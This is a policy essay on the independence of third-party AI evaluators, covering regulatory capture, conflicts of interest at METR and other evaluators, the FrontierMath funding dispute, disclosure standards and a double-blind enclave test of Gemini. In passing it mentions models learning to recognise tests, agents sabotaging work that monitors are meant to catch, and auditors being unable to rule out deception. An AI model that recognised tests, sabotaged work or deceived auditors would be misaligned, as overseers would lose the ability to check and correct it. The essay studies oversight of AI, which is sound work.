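This is the most plausible case of corrosive capture in AI evaluation so far. Two states dropped a duty that would have made developers more accountable, after companies had worked hard against both bills. But the companies' opposition may not have caused the change. Opposing a whole bill is different from getting one clause removed, and legislators had their own reasons to doubt that there were enough qualified auditors. If a letter surfaced in which a company asked Wiener to cut the audit clause days before he did so, it would be strong evidence of capture.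 Illinois is also evidence that the industry doesn't always win.

Companies have tried to get the federal government to override state AI laws. In March 2025, OpenAI proposed that developers who voluntarily worked with the federal government be shielded from state AI rules. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws. Carpenter and Moss list federal override of state laws among the ways that regulation has been weakened, citing federal banking agencies that blocked state mortgage laws before the 2008 financial crisis.

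The opposite accusation is that some developers want regulation because it would hurt their rivals. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The accusation follows Stigler's theory of regulation and has some plausibility, because Anthropic now wants Congress to require embedded evaluators, which it already has and most of its competitors do not. But rules that protect established companies normally burden newcomers, whereas the heaviest duties in SB 53 apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Sacks would need to show that the law helps Anthropic at the public's expense, and that Anthropic intended this.

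Evaluators have an interest too. Compulsory audits would bring them work, so their advice on audit laws deserves the same scrutiny as the companies'.

Three proposals in Congress would go further than any state has. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is closest to the FDA's system because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. None of the three had become law by early December 2026.

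### The industry's case for going slowly

Developers' best argument against strict rules is that the science of testing isn't ready. The Frontier Model Forum says there are no technical standards for testing frontier models, so assessors design their studies differently and their results are hard to compare. A law that fixed today's methods could oblige companies to keep running tests that models had learned to recognise. This is a good argument against writing particular tests into law, but a much weaker one against requiring developers to admit competent outsiders and let them choose their methods, because uncertain results are harder to check from outside and easier for an interested party to interpret in its own favour.

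Drug regulation offers some support for this reply. When Congress first required proof that drugs worked, in 1962, many companies did not run well-controlled trials. The requirement gave them a reason to learn how, and probably improved trial methods more than waiting for the methods to mature would have. But the randomised trial was already available as a statistical method for testing drugs, and AI evaluation has no method as well established.

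The cost argument is weaker for the largest developers, which spend far more on a single training run than a drug company pays the FDA to review an application. Fully repeating a company's tests does take a lot of staff time and computing power, as the forum says. That cost is a problem for small developers, which is a reason to exempt them.

The hardest problem is finding experts who are independent. Few people understand both frontier models and a field such as virology, and many of those who do work for developers or used to. Excluding everyone with recent ties to the industry might leave a regulator with nobody competent to appoint, but with no exclusions, evaluators could judge the work of people who were their colleagues a month earlier. Even Uuk, who wants stricter rules on independence, would let experts move straight from a developer into evaluation for the Commission until August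 2028, provided that they cut their current ties and declare their past ones. After that, a conflict of interest in the previous 12 months would disqualify them. He would also bar evaluators from taking a job with a developer for a year after their appointment ends. That rule would apply immediately and is meant to stop evaluators from writing favorable reports in the hope of being hired.

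## Evaluators who work inside the company

An evaluator who works alongside a company's engineers may hear from one of them over lunch that a safety monitor was off for a week. But after a year of working together, the evaluator may also have come to share the engineer's view that such a lapse is nothing to worry about.

There is some evidence from banking that supervisors are more effective when they are close to the firms they oversee. In *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (2021), Radhakrishnan Gopalan, Ankit Kalda and Asaf Manela studied what happened when an American bank regulator closed some of its field offices. Banks that those offices had supervised paid out more cash, relied more on borrowed money and became more likely to fail than similar banks nearby. The local supervisors had apparently been restraining them. Being close also has a drawback, which is harder to measure.

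### What cultural capture is

Cultural capture happens when people who are supposed to judge an organisation gradually adopt its assumptions without being rewarded or threatened. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the law professor James Kwak argued that regulators more readily accept a view when it comes from people they identify with, admire or know socially.

Suppose an evaluator calls a developer's monitor inadequate in January and adequate in June. The change could have several causes:

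| Cause | What happened in between | What would probably undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Bribery | The company gave the evaluator something in return | Exposure |
| Payment pressure | The evaluator feared losing the work | A guaranteed fee |
| Cultural capture | The evaluator came to share the engineers' idea of what is normal | Time away from the engineers |
| Good evidence | The company showed that the monitor catches more than the January test suggested | Only better evidence |

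An evaluator who has undergone cultural capture sincerely believes that good evidence changed their mind. One way to test this is to give the same evidence to a competent person who has never met the company's engineers. If that person reaches the same conclusion, capture is unlikely. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because the outsider may lack knowledge that people on site have but never write down.

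### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic has compared METR's team to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, keeps examiners at the biggest ones all year. These examiners read internal reports, attend meetings and test whether the banks' controls work.

| | Resident bank examiners | METR at Anthropic |
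|---|---|---|
| Basis of access | Law | Anthropic's consent |
| Power to get answers | They can question staff under oath, and obstructing them is a crime | Anthropic's promise to cooperate |
| After a bad finding | Their agency can order changes, fine the bank or remove its managers | METR can publish |
| What the public learns | Very little, because examination reports are confidential | METR's conclusions, with redactions |

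METR's evaluators do similar daily work to bank examiners but don't have the same power. SE Gyges argues that either Amodei believes METR can check Anthropic as a government regulator checks a bank, or he never really meant to suggest that METR could be a meaningful check, and that in either case something has gone badly wrong in forming and communicating the policy. METR's position is better only in that it publishes its reports. An examiner can stay too friendly with a bank for years without outsiders noticing, while METR's readers can at least compare one report with the next.

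SE Gyges also thinks METR has too few people for the job. The OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when one trading unit lost more than $6 billion. A Senate inquiry found that the examiners did not notice when some of the unit's regular reports stopped arriving. Anthropic is a far smaller company, so METR's six people may be able to cover more of it, but the JPMorgan case shows that even a large team with legal powers can fail to notice missing information.

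### The Federal Reserve Bank of New York

The best-known account of cultural capture came from a regulator's inquiry into itself. After the 2008 financial crisis, William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim interviewed dozens of employees and delivered a confidential report in 2009.

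Beim found that the New York Fed deferred too much to the banks it supervised. One employee told his team, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Much of the report concerned the New York Fed's own hierarchy, where examiners feared contradicting their bosses and the search for consensus weakened their findings. Beim recommended hiring people who would speak up and encouraging them to do so. The report relies on interviews, so it can't show how much the deference changed any particular decision, but the interviewees had little reason to exaggerate their own employer's faults.

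Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, was one of the specialists the New York Fed hired afterwards. It assigned her to Goldman Sachs in late 2011. She concluded that the bank had no company-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Fed's guidance. Her superior thought Goldman did have a policy, whatever its faults, and pressed her to change her conclusion. She refused, and the New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after about seven months.

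Segarra had secretly recorded some 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* reported on the recordings in 2014. In one, a senior supervisor calls a Goldman deal with the Spanish bank Santander "legal but shady". The team raised the deal with Goldman gently, yet one examiner worried afterwards that they had discouraged the bank from disclosing such things in future.

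The New York Fed replied that it had dismissed Segarra solely for her performance, and it categorically rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision. Goldman said it had long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts of interest. The courts threw out Segarra's lawsuit without deciding who was right, because the whistleblower law she relied on covered breaches of laws and regulations, not of Fed guidance.

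The dismissal therefore proves little. The recordings are better evidence, although they come from one team and one side of the dispute. The examiner's worry about discouraging disclosure is reasonable for anyone who depends on a host's openness, and METR has more reason for it than the New York Fed had because METR can't compel answers.

### Boeing's employees as the regulator's representatives

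The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has too few engineers to check every part of a new design, so it lets manufacturers' employees approve some of the work on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these employees itself, and they reported to it directly. Under a system that began in 2009, Boeing selected and managed them.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Each time, a faulty sensor led an automatic system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) found that several times, Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew of a safety problem and did not tell the agency. In one case, they knew that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and had called the result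 "catastrophic".

The committee also obtained a survey Boeing had conducted of these employees in November 2016, while the MAX was going through certification. Of those who answered, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey measured perceptions, so it doesn't show how often the pressure changed a decision. But because some employees were worried about reporting pressure, the number of complaints would probably have understated the problem.

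Boeing paid these evaluators and decided on their promotions, so the pressure on them came mostly from that control rather than from company culture. METR's staff are in a much stronger position, so the Boeing case is more useful as a warning about letting a company choose and manage the people who check it. Boeing later changed the reporting lines, but an expert panel appointed by the FAA concluded in 2024 that the company could still retaliate against evaluators, for instance through their salaries.

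### Analysts who went to work for the companies they rated

The prospect of a future job may also influence an evaluator. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia studied credit analysts who left rating agencies for companies they had rated, comparing each analyst's ratings with those other agencies gave the same company. Before moving, the analysts became more generous to their future employers, but not to the other companies they rated. This makes it unlikely that they were generous by temperament or had become more optimistic in general.

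*The Job Rating Game* (2020), by Elisabeth Kempf, linked the careers of Moody's analysts to the products they had rated and found that investment banks were more likely to hire the more accurate analysts. An analyst who hopes for such a job therefore has a reason to rate accurately. However, ratings were less accurate on the small share of deals that an analyst's own future employer had underwritten.

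The two studies are compatible because the prospect of a job in the industry can improve an analyst's work in general, even though the prospect of a job at one company damages the analyst's work on that company. A sensible rule would focus on this conflict of interest and leave people free to move within the industry. American law takes roughly this approach to rating agencies. When an analyst leaves for a company they recently rated, the agency must review those ratings and correct any that the conflict influenced.

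Developers probably also want to hire evaluators who are good at finding faults. But they can reward accuracy only where they can observe it, and they can't observe it for most judgements about rare catastrophes.

### Jobs, shares and social ties in AI evaluation

Evaluators and developers recruit from the same small group of people. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) cites METR's own disclosures to show that its November assessment of Anthropic included an evaluator who was in talks with the company about a job. The answer on simultaneous employment was still "No" on the checklist for AEF-1, a disclosure standard that METR uses. That answer was correct because the question covers only whether staff currently work for the developer or its direct competitors.

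METR deserves credit for disclosing the talks, but disclosure seems too weak a remedy because Cornaggia and colleagues found inflated ratings in this same situation. An OCC examiner who starts looking for a job at a bank has to stop working on that bank. METR could adopt the same rule, although losing one of six team members partway through would hurt the assessment. No public evidence suggests that the talks changed METR's conclusions, and METR criticised Anthropic's wording in the same report.

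People also move from developers to evaluators. Bak-Coleman notes that a researcher who had left OpenAI worked on METR's joint report on four developers, including OpenAI, and that the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the earlier job. A former employee may go easy on old colleagues or bear a grudge, but also knows where to look for problems. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months. Adding a similar question to AEF-1 would take almost no effort.

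Former employees may still own shares. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, and Apollo Research bars anyone with a financial interest in a developer from evaluating it. Both rules cover individuals' holdings, but a company can also own part of an evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators. According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

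Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. The refusal is reassuring about Goodfire's motives. But an evaluator whose owners might sell to the company it is evaluating has a much larger conflict of interest than an individual evaluator who hopes to get a job there. OpenAI could reduce this conflict by ruling out a purchase until some time after the assessment ends.

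Social ties are harder to regulate than financial ones. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Cultural capture at METR could therefore have begun long before anyone moved into Anthropic's offices. SE Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic. That standard may be too strict for a field this small, but an evaluator could at least apply it when choosing who leads an assessment.

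METR's published work gives a rough baseline. In May 2026, before its team was embedded at Anthropic, METR found "significant issues" with the analytical rigour of Anthropic's case on automated research. The team still criticised Anthropic in a November report, but that came out only three weeks after Anthropic announced the new access. A comparison with METR's reports in late 2027 will be more informative, especially if METR then accepts, without citing new evidence, arguments it rejected in May 2026.

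### What the company's own precautions do

OpenAI must approve the staff whom Transluce sends. A company can reasonably run background checks before showing outsiders its most valuable secrets. But an unlimited right of approval would also let it reject researchers who have written harsh reports about it, and evaluators might stop proposing them. A fair compromise would allow the company to refuse people only on stated security grounds and let the evaluator publish the number of refusals.

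One idea that Reuters reported is to have employees watch embedded teams at work. This would protect secrets to some extent, but the observers would also learn which records interested the evaluators and which employees spoke to them. Boeing's survey suggests how many people might then keep quiet. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, instead calls for "candid and direct one-on-one communication with relevant staff". Electronically logging which files evaluators open would deter theft without putting an observer in the room during interviews.

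The companies also discussed banning evaluators from serving two developers at once, which would address a reasonable fear of leaks. In 2014, a Goldman Sachs employee who had come from the New York Fed obtained confidential regulatory documents from a former colleague there, and Goldman later paid New York State's regulator $50 million over the leak. But such a ban would make cultural capture worse. An evaluator who works only at Anthropic has no other company to compare it with, and may come to regard its habits as the normal way to build AI. The evaluator would also have no other client if Anthropic ended the arrangement. Applying the ban to individuals, and letting the organisation serve several developers with separate teams, would protect most of the secrets with less risk of capture or dependence on one company.

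### Remedies in a small field

Rotation limits how long evaluators stay with the same company. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman identifies the US nuclear regulator's resident inspectors as a model for embedded evaluation. Those inspectors can stay at one plant for up to seven years. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency generally moves its lead examiners at large banks after five years. Two years might be more suitable for AI companies because they change so fast, but short stays are expensive.

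Suppose five developers each host six evaluators, for a total of 30 places. Each evaluator stays for two years, then waits a year before moving to a rival company, so that the secrets they know become outdated. At any time a third of the evaluators are waiting, so the system needs 45 people. If newcomers take six months to learn a company's systems, they spend a quarter of each stay learning. With four-year stays, the system would need about 38 people, who would spend an eighth of each stay learning. These numbers are invented, but they show why rotation and secrecy together could quickly use up the supply of qualified people, who perhaps number a few hundred.

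Cooling-off periods deal with job offers by making people wait before they can accept them. Since 2005, senior American bank examiners have had to wait a year before working for a bank they recently oversaw. Brundage and colleagues want such periods for moves in both directions, but evaluators would have trouble imposing them by contract. METR is in California, which generally refuses to enforce agreements that stop people from taking a new job. An agreement between METR and Anthropic not to hire each other's staff might also break competition law. An effective rule would probably need legislation, as the one for bank examiners did. A one-year wait would also deter some good candidates from becoming evaluators, since developers can pay far more than nonprofits and AI changes a lot in a year. A six-month wait that applied only to the company the person evaluated would keep most of the benefit.

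Divestment is a much smaller loss to an evaluation because the evaluator sells their shares and can keep working on it. Selling has become easier at Anthropic since the company's stock market listing in November, although newly listed companies often restrict early sales by insiders. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell, in which case the evaluator can evaluate a different developer.

The most promising remedy is probably a second team that stays off site. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal and colleagues studied American state-chartered banks, which state and federal supervisors examine in turn on a fixed schedule. They report that federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating about twice as often as state supervisors did. Because both examined the same banks, differences between banks can't explain the gap. Banks also failed more often in states where the state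 supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones, which suggests that the stricter judgement was often the better one. State supervisors may have been lenient out of concern for the local economy, so the study isn't a direct test of cultural capture. But it does show that a second set of examiners can reveal a bias that nobody would see in the first set's work alone.

For AI, the team on site would write up its evidence separately from its conclusions. The off-site team would read only the evidence and reach its own conclusions before the two teams compared theirs. If they disagreed, they would publish the disagreement, as the AI Evaluator Forum's letter encourages evaluators to do. Evaluators waiting out the year between two developers, such as the 15 in the example above, could do this work. Some evidence would be too secret to take off site. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing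 the most sensitive material only to part of an audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The off-site team would then have to take some evidence on trust, and should say which.

A second team drawn from the same circle might share the first team's assumptions. Bak-Coleman finds that the same names recur across the evaluators' boards and staff, including a METR board member who was a founding adviser to Transluce. Adding one or two people from aviation safety or bank supervision would help. They would need more time to understand the evidence, but they would not already know what AI companies regard as normal.

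## When an evaluator's report deserves belief

How far readers should believe a report depends on the evaluator's competence and evidence as well as its independence from the AI industry, so a less independent evaluator is sometimes more believable.

A report from an evaluator with a conflict of interest can be much easier to believe than one from an independent evaluator. Suppose a small charity that takes no money from anyone connected with AI asks a new model 20 questions about growing viruses, gets no useful answers, and announces that the model can't help anyone make a biological weapon. Nobody at the charity is a biologist, and it used an ordinary account, so safeguards may have blocked answers the model could otherwise have given. Now suppose a developer pays a contractor to measure how often one of its open-weight models fixes software bugs. The contractor publishes its questions,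 settings and code, and three universities get the same result.

Repeating the contractor's test confirms its figures but doesn't show that bug-fixing was the right thing to test, and the developer may have influenced that choice. Outsiders also can't repeat most of the important evaluations of 2026 because they lack the same access. Independence matters most in those cases, because readers have to take the evaluator's word.

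### Good news from someone free to publish bad news

A favourable report is worth more if the same evaluator could and would have published an unfavourable one. Suppose readers think there is a 50% chance that a company's safety monitor works. A competent evaluator would approve a working monitor 90% of the time and a faulty one 20% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the circumstances behind a favourable report matter:

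| What lies behind the favourable report | Chance that the monitor works |
|---|---|
| One evaluator that would have published a bad result | 82% |
| Three evaluators, from whose reports the company publishes one good one | 67% |
| One evaluator that turns half of its bad findings into good ones | 61% |
| An evaluator that approves everything | 50% |

The first figure is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2). In the second row, a faulty monitor has a 49% chance of getting at least one approval (1 − 0.8³), if the evaluators err independently.

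When a veto covers a single evaluation and readers know that only one took place, a favourable report still raises the chance to 82%, because the veto would not have changed it. But readers rarely know how many evaluations there were, and they don't see the unfavourable reports, each of which would have lowered the chance to 11%.

### How weak evaluations create unearned trust

A company can truthfully announce that independent experts tested its model, even if the experts had only two days and an ordinary account. Many customers and legislators will remember the test but not how limited it was. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

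Small samples are a common weakness. A model that gave no harmful answers to the charity's 20 questions could still give them up to 14% of the time, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 300 questions and still no harmful answers, that limit would fall to 1%. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), gives a similar example. If a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, its score on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better.

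A weak evaluation can still help the company find a fault it had missed, but it does harm if it makes people less cautious. Evaluators could reduce this risk by stating the evaluation's main limits in the first paragraph of the report, and by signing a contract that requires the company to link to the full report whenever it mentions the evaluation.

### FrontierMath

The research group Epoch AI damaged its credibility by disclosing too little about a benchmark that was itself hard to fault. In November 2024, it announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult unpublished mathematics problems. The next month, OpenAI said its new model o3 had scored just over 25%, while earlier models had scored less than 2%, as Fortune (2025) reported. Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark only after that announcement.

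A contractor for Epoch AI complained in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that the more than 60 mathematicians who had written problems did not know of OpenAI's role, and that most believed only Epoch AI would use their work (The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*).

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and their solutions, apart from a holdout set of 50 whose solutions it would not receive. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with anyone else. Epoch AI had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement publicly, though it admitted it could have told the mathematicians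 that an AI company was paying.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, and Epoch AI said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to. But outsiders had mistakenly taken the score as a result on questions no developer had seen. Epoch AI also went slightly wrong when it first tried to reassure critics. Its associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said the holdout set "enables us to independently verify model capabilities", while the clarification said Epoch AI was still finalising the set.

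Besiroglu apologised and said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to be open with contributors. Epoch AI promised to disclose sponsorship and data rights from the start in future. The holdout set is a stronger remedy because it doesn't rely on promises, although OpenAI still gets the 50 questions and could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them.

Epoch AI did more for its reputation in April 2025, when it tested the released version of OpenAI's o3 and published a score of about 10%. This showed that it was willing to publish an awkward result about the company that had paid for the benchmark. The result does not show that OpenAI had misreported the earlier score, since the December version may have used more computing power and the set of problems had changed.

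### What AEF-1 requires

ISED lists what readers need to judge a report: its purpose, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty, and the evaluator's relationship with the developer. It acknowledges that evaluators have to withhold some details, such as ways around a model's safeguards, but recommends that they describe what is missing. METR's statement about whether redactions affected its conclusions is one way to do this. ISED also suggests giving more detail to governments and developers than to the public.

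In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations, published a standard based on some of these ideas, called AEF-1 or Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations. It is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist that evaluators can publish with a report. METR, Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio were among the first to adopt it.

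Bak-Coleman examines its clauses on independence and finds gaps in them:

| Clause | What it covers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | The developer must not have had organisational or financial control over the evaluator | Control by a rival developer |
| 2.4 | The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation | Anything the evaluator doesn't consider relevant |
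| 2.4(3) | Disclosure of stakes in the evaluator, including a competitor's | AI shares held by the evaluator's donors |
| 2.4(5) | Whether staff on the evaluation also work for the developer or a direct competitor | Recent jobs, past consulting and job offers |

The gap on consulting has already come up in practice. A researcher who had advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to the GPT-4o system card later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. There is no evidence that this earlier work affected the report, but a reader would want to know about it.

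Bak-Coleman also imagines an evaluator who gives his shares in a developer to his sister, takes money from a charity run by an investor in the developer, and accepts a job at the developer during the evaluation. The checklist has no specific question that would reveal any of this, which is a fair criticism, but the general duty in clause 2.4 seems to cover all three actions. METR disclosed the job talks between one of its evaluators and Anthropic even though no checklist question covered them, but the gaps matter most for evaluators who are less forthcoming.

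Two American heart associations treat a tie to a maker of a competing drug as a relevant conflict of interest. Someone with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. An AI evaluator with a stake in a rival developer could similarly be allowed to help gather evidence but not to decide the conclusions.

The standard's origins are also a reason for some caution. Transluce's *Governance* says that Transluce founded and chairs the forum, so evaluators are writing the rules by which readers will judge them. Industry bodies often write their own rules, and AEF-1 is still better than having no common questions, but someone outside the field should help revise it.

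### Reporting what the developer refused

The forum's open letter calls for evaluators to be open about the nature of their access and the terms of the evaluation (AI Evaluator Forum). A description of access alone can mislead, because a reader who learns that an evaluator read 1,000 transcripts can't tell whether it had asked for 50,000. Transluce's promise to publish what it requested from OpenAI and what OpenAI declined would solve this. For an evaluation of a safety monitor, such a record might look like this:

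| Request | Answer | Effect on the conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor logs for released models | Granted in full | None |
| Monitor logs for an internal prototype | Refused, because the product is secret | They do not apply to the prototype |
| Interviews with five engineers | Two granted | The evaluator can't say whether the monitor was ever off |

The last column is the most useful. A company may have good reasons for a refusal, but the reader lacks the same information whether or not it does.

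A record of refused requests has weaknesses. An evaluator that expects a refusal may never ask, so the record looks clean even though the investigation was poor. A company can also keep promising an answer until the evaluation ends, so evaluators should list unanswered requests with the refusals. Publishing some requests would reveal a secret, and the evaluator would have to describe those in general terms.

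### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026 so that readers could see how much confidence an audit can support. They differ from the access levels described earlier, AL1 to AL3, which grade only what an evaluator gets to see. An AAL depends largely on how much the auditors have to assume about the company's honesty:

| Level | Reliance on the company | Status |
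|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavy. Auditors depend on information the company provides and can mainly assess a particular system | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Less. Auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Little. Auditors take fewer assumptions for granted, but can't fully rule out deception | Not yet feasible |
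| AAL-4 | None that matters. Auditors can rule out significant deception | Not yet feasible |

METR's investigation at OpenAI shows how relying on a company for data could lead an evaluator to wrong conclusions even when nobody is lying. The team first received incomplete data, which an AAL-1 audit might have accepted.

The top levels are out of reach because, to rule out a hidden model, auditors would have to account for all the company's computing power, including any it rented elsewhere. They would also need a way to confirm that nobody had edited the logs before handing them over. Brundage and colleagues attribute the difficulty to both organisational and technical obstacles, and want leading developers to take part in early trials.

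The levels would be most useful for preventing the unearned trust described above. If a company said only that it had passed an audit, people would ask at what level. But a single number can also mislead, because an AAL-2 audit of a company's security does not test whether its models deceive people, and a competent AAL-1 audit may be better evidence than a careless AAL-2 one.

### The double-blind test of Gemini

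Evaluators who use a developer's servers expose their questions to the developer, while a developer that hands over its model risks losing its most valuable secret. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that avoided both problems by using hardware in place of some of the trust between the two sides. The tests used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model that was already more than a year old.

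The main evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that Miles Brundage runs. It used questions that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, from the reserve set of the safety benchmark AILuminate. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own secret questions. Google hid the model's weights and the code that runs it, and the evaluators hid their questions and the model's answers.

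Both tests took place in a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt whatever they hold in memory. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign messages that anyone can check against the manufacturer's public certificates. When the enclave starts, it produces a signed hash of its software, which would reveal any alteration. The proposed procedure is as follows:

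1. The two sides agree on the test, and one of them starts the enclave.
2. Each side checks the signed hash, to confirm that the enclave is running the software they agreed on.
3. Each side uploads its secrets and code in encrypted form. It may black out parts of the code.
4. A tool checks that the blacked-out parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
5. Both sides review what they can see of each other's code and approve it.
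6. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the two sides agreed should have them, and shuts down.

The fourth step lets an evaluator accept code it can't read. The pilot did not fully complete this step, because Google would have had to rebuild too much of Gemini's software from publicly available parts. AVERI therefore could not confirm that every hidden part was harmless, and it knew this when it accepted the arrangement.

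There were two other weaknesses. Outsiders could not build an identical copy of the enclave's operating system from its source code, so they could not independently confirm what the hash stood for. Google's own services also signed and verified the enclave's report about itself. The method is meant to be safe unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude, but here the cloud provider was also the company under evaluation.

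Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write for Google DeepMind in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Given the limits listed in the technical report, it would be more accurate to say that Google would have had to cheat deliberately, and with some difficulty, to see the prompts. That is still a large improvement on sending Google the questions and trusting it not to keep them. The report deserves credit for listing these limits, especially as half of its 30 authors have a Google affiliation.

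The hash covers the software, so it can't show whether the weights inside the enclave belong to the model that customers use. Evaluators could partly check this by asking both versions some non-secret questions and comparing the answers.

Google and its partners published the method but no safety score. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers from its test, then sent Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. AVERI took no payment for the work, though it accepts free model access from Google and other developers. The public learned that such a test is possible but not how Gemini performed. That is reasonable for a pilot, but a future evaluation on these terms would give readers no result to judge.

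The technology is improving quickly. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the British institute used only public material: the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset. OpenMined, the nonprofit that makes the software, says in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the 2026 tests were the first to protect both sides' real secrets. Trask and colleagues estimate that the method adds less than 5% to the computation needed, and say that legal agreements and code review are now the main obstacle. The method can't yet handle larger models, which need many machines.

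Even a perfect enclave would solve only some of the field's problems. It protects test questions, which helps most with disputes like the one over FrontierMath. In the pilot, the evaluators saw only the model's answers and learned nothing about its training or how Google uses its models internally.

### Access and evidence

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is a useful objection to the autumn's promises of employee-like access. An evaluator with a badge and a company laptop may still miss things, as the bank examiners at JPMorgan Chase did.

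Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a partial answer by proposing that each assessment be built around verifying or falsifying the developer's specific safety claims. Suppose a company claims that its monitor catches at least 90% of sabotage by its agents. The evaluator can state beforehand what result would disprove this, plant 200 acts of sabotage, and count how many the monitor catches. If it catches 150, or 75%, the claim is false, whether the evaluator is friendly or hostile to the company. A report that describes six weeks of meetings and concludes that the company takes monitoring seriously gives readers much less evidence.

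Under this approach, a developer can avoid claiming anything about its weakest safeguards. Evaluators therefore need time to look for problems that nobody has made a claim about.

The slogan is also wrong if it implies that an evaluator's access shouldn't affect what readers believe. When METR says that it read the evidence Anthropic redacted and that the evidence supports its conclusion, readers have more reason to believe the conclusion than if METR had seen only the public version. They are relying on METR's judgement, so this evidence is only as good as METR's record. It may still be the best evidence they can get for a claim that outsiders can't check at all.

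### Accrediting and inspecting the evaluators

Most readers can't assess an evaluator's record themselves, so several groups want someone to do it for them. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with tiers and specialties. They also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an evaluator's accreditation. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) would combine accreditation with funding. The funding would make evaluators less dependent on developers, but a body that had funded an evaluator for years might be reluctant to declare it incompetent.

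Accreditation alone is probably not enough, since the risk of losing their certificates did not keep Gujarat's pollution auditors honest. Inspecting evaluators' work seems more promising.

The model for this is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and check whether the firm had enough evidence for its opinion in each.

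Some of the best evidence that inspecting auditors improves their work comes from foreign audit firms with clients listed in the United States. Some countries let the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, inspect firms on their territory, and others refused. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, found that firms open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls than the other firms did. These differences did not exist before inspections began, so the prospect of an inspection probably improved the audits, although countries that refuse inspections may differ in other ways.

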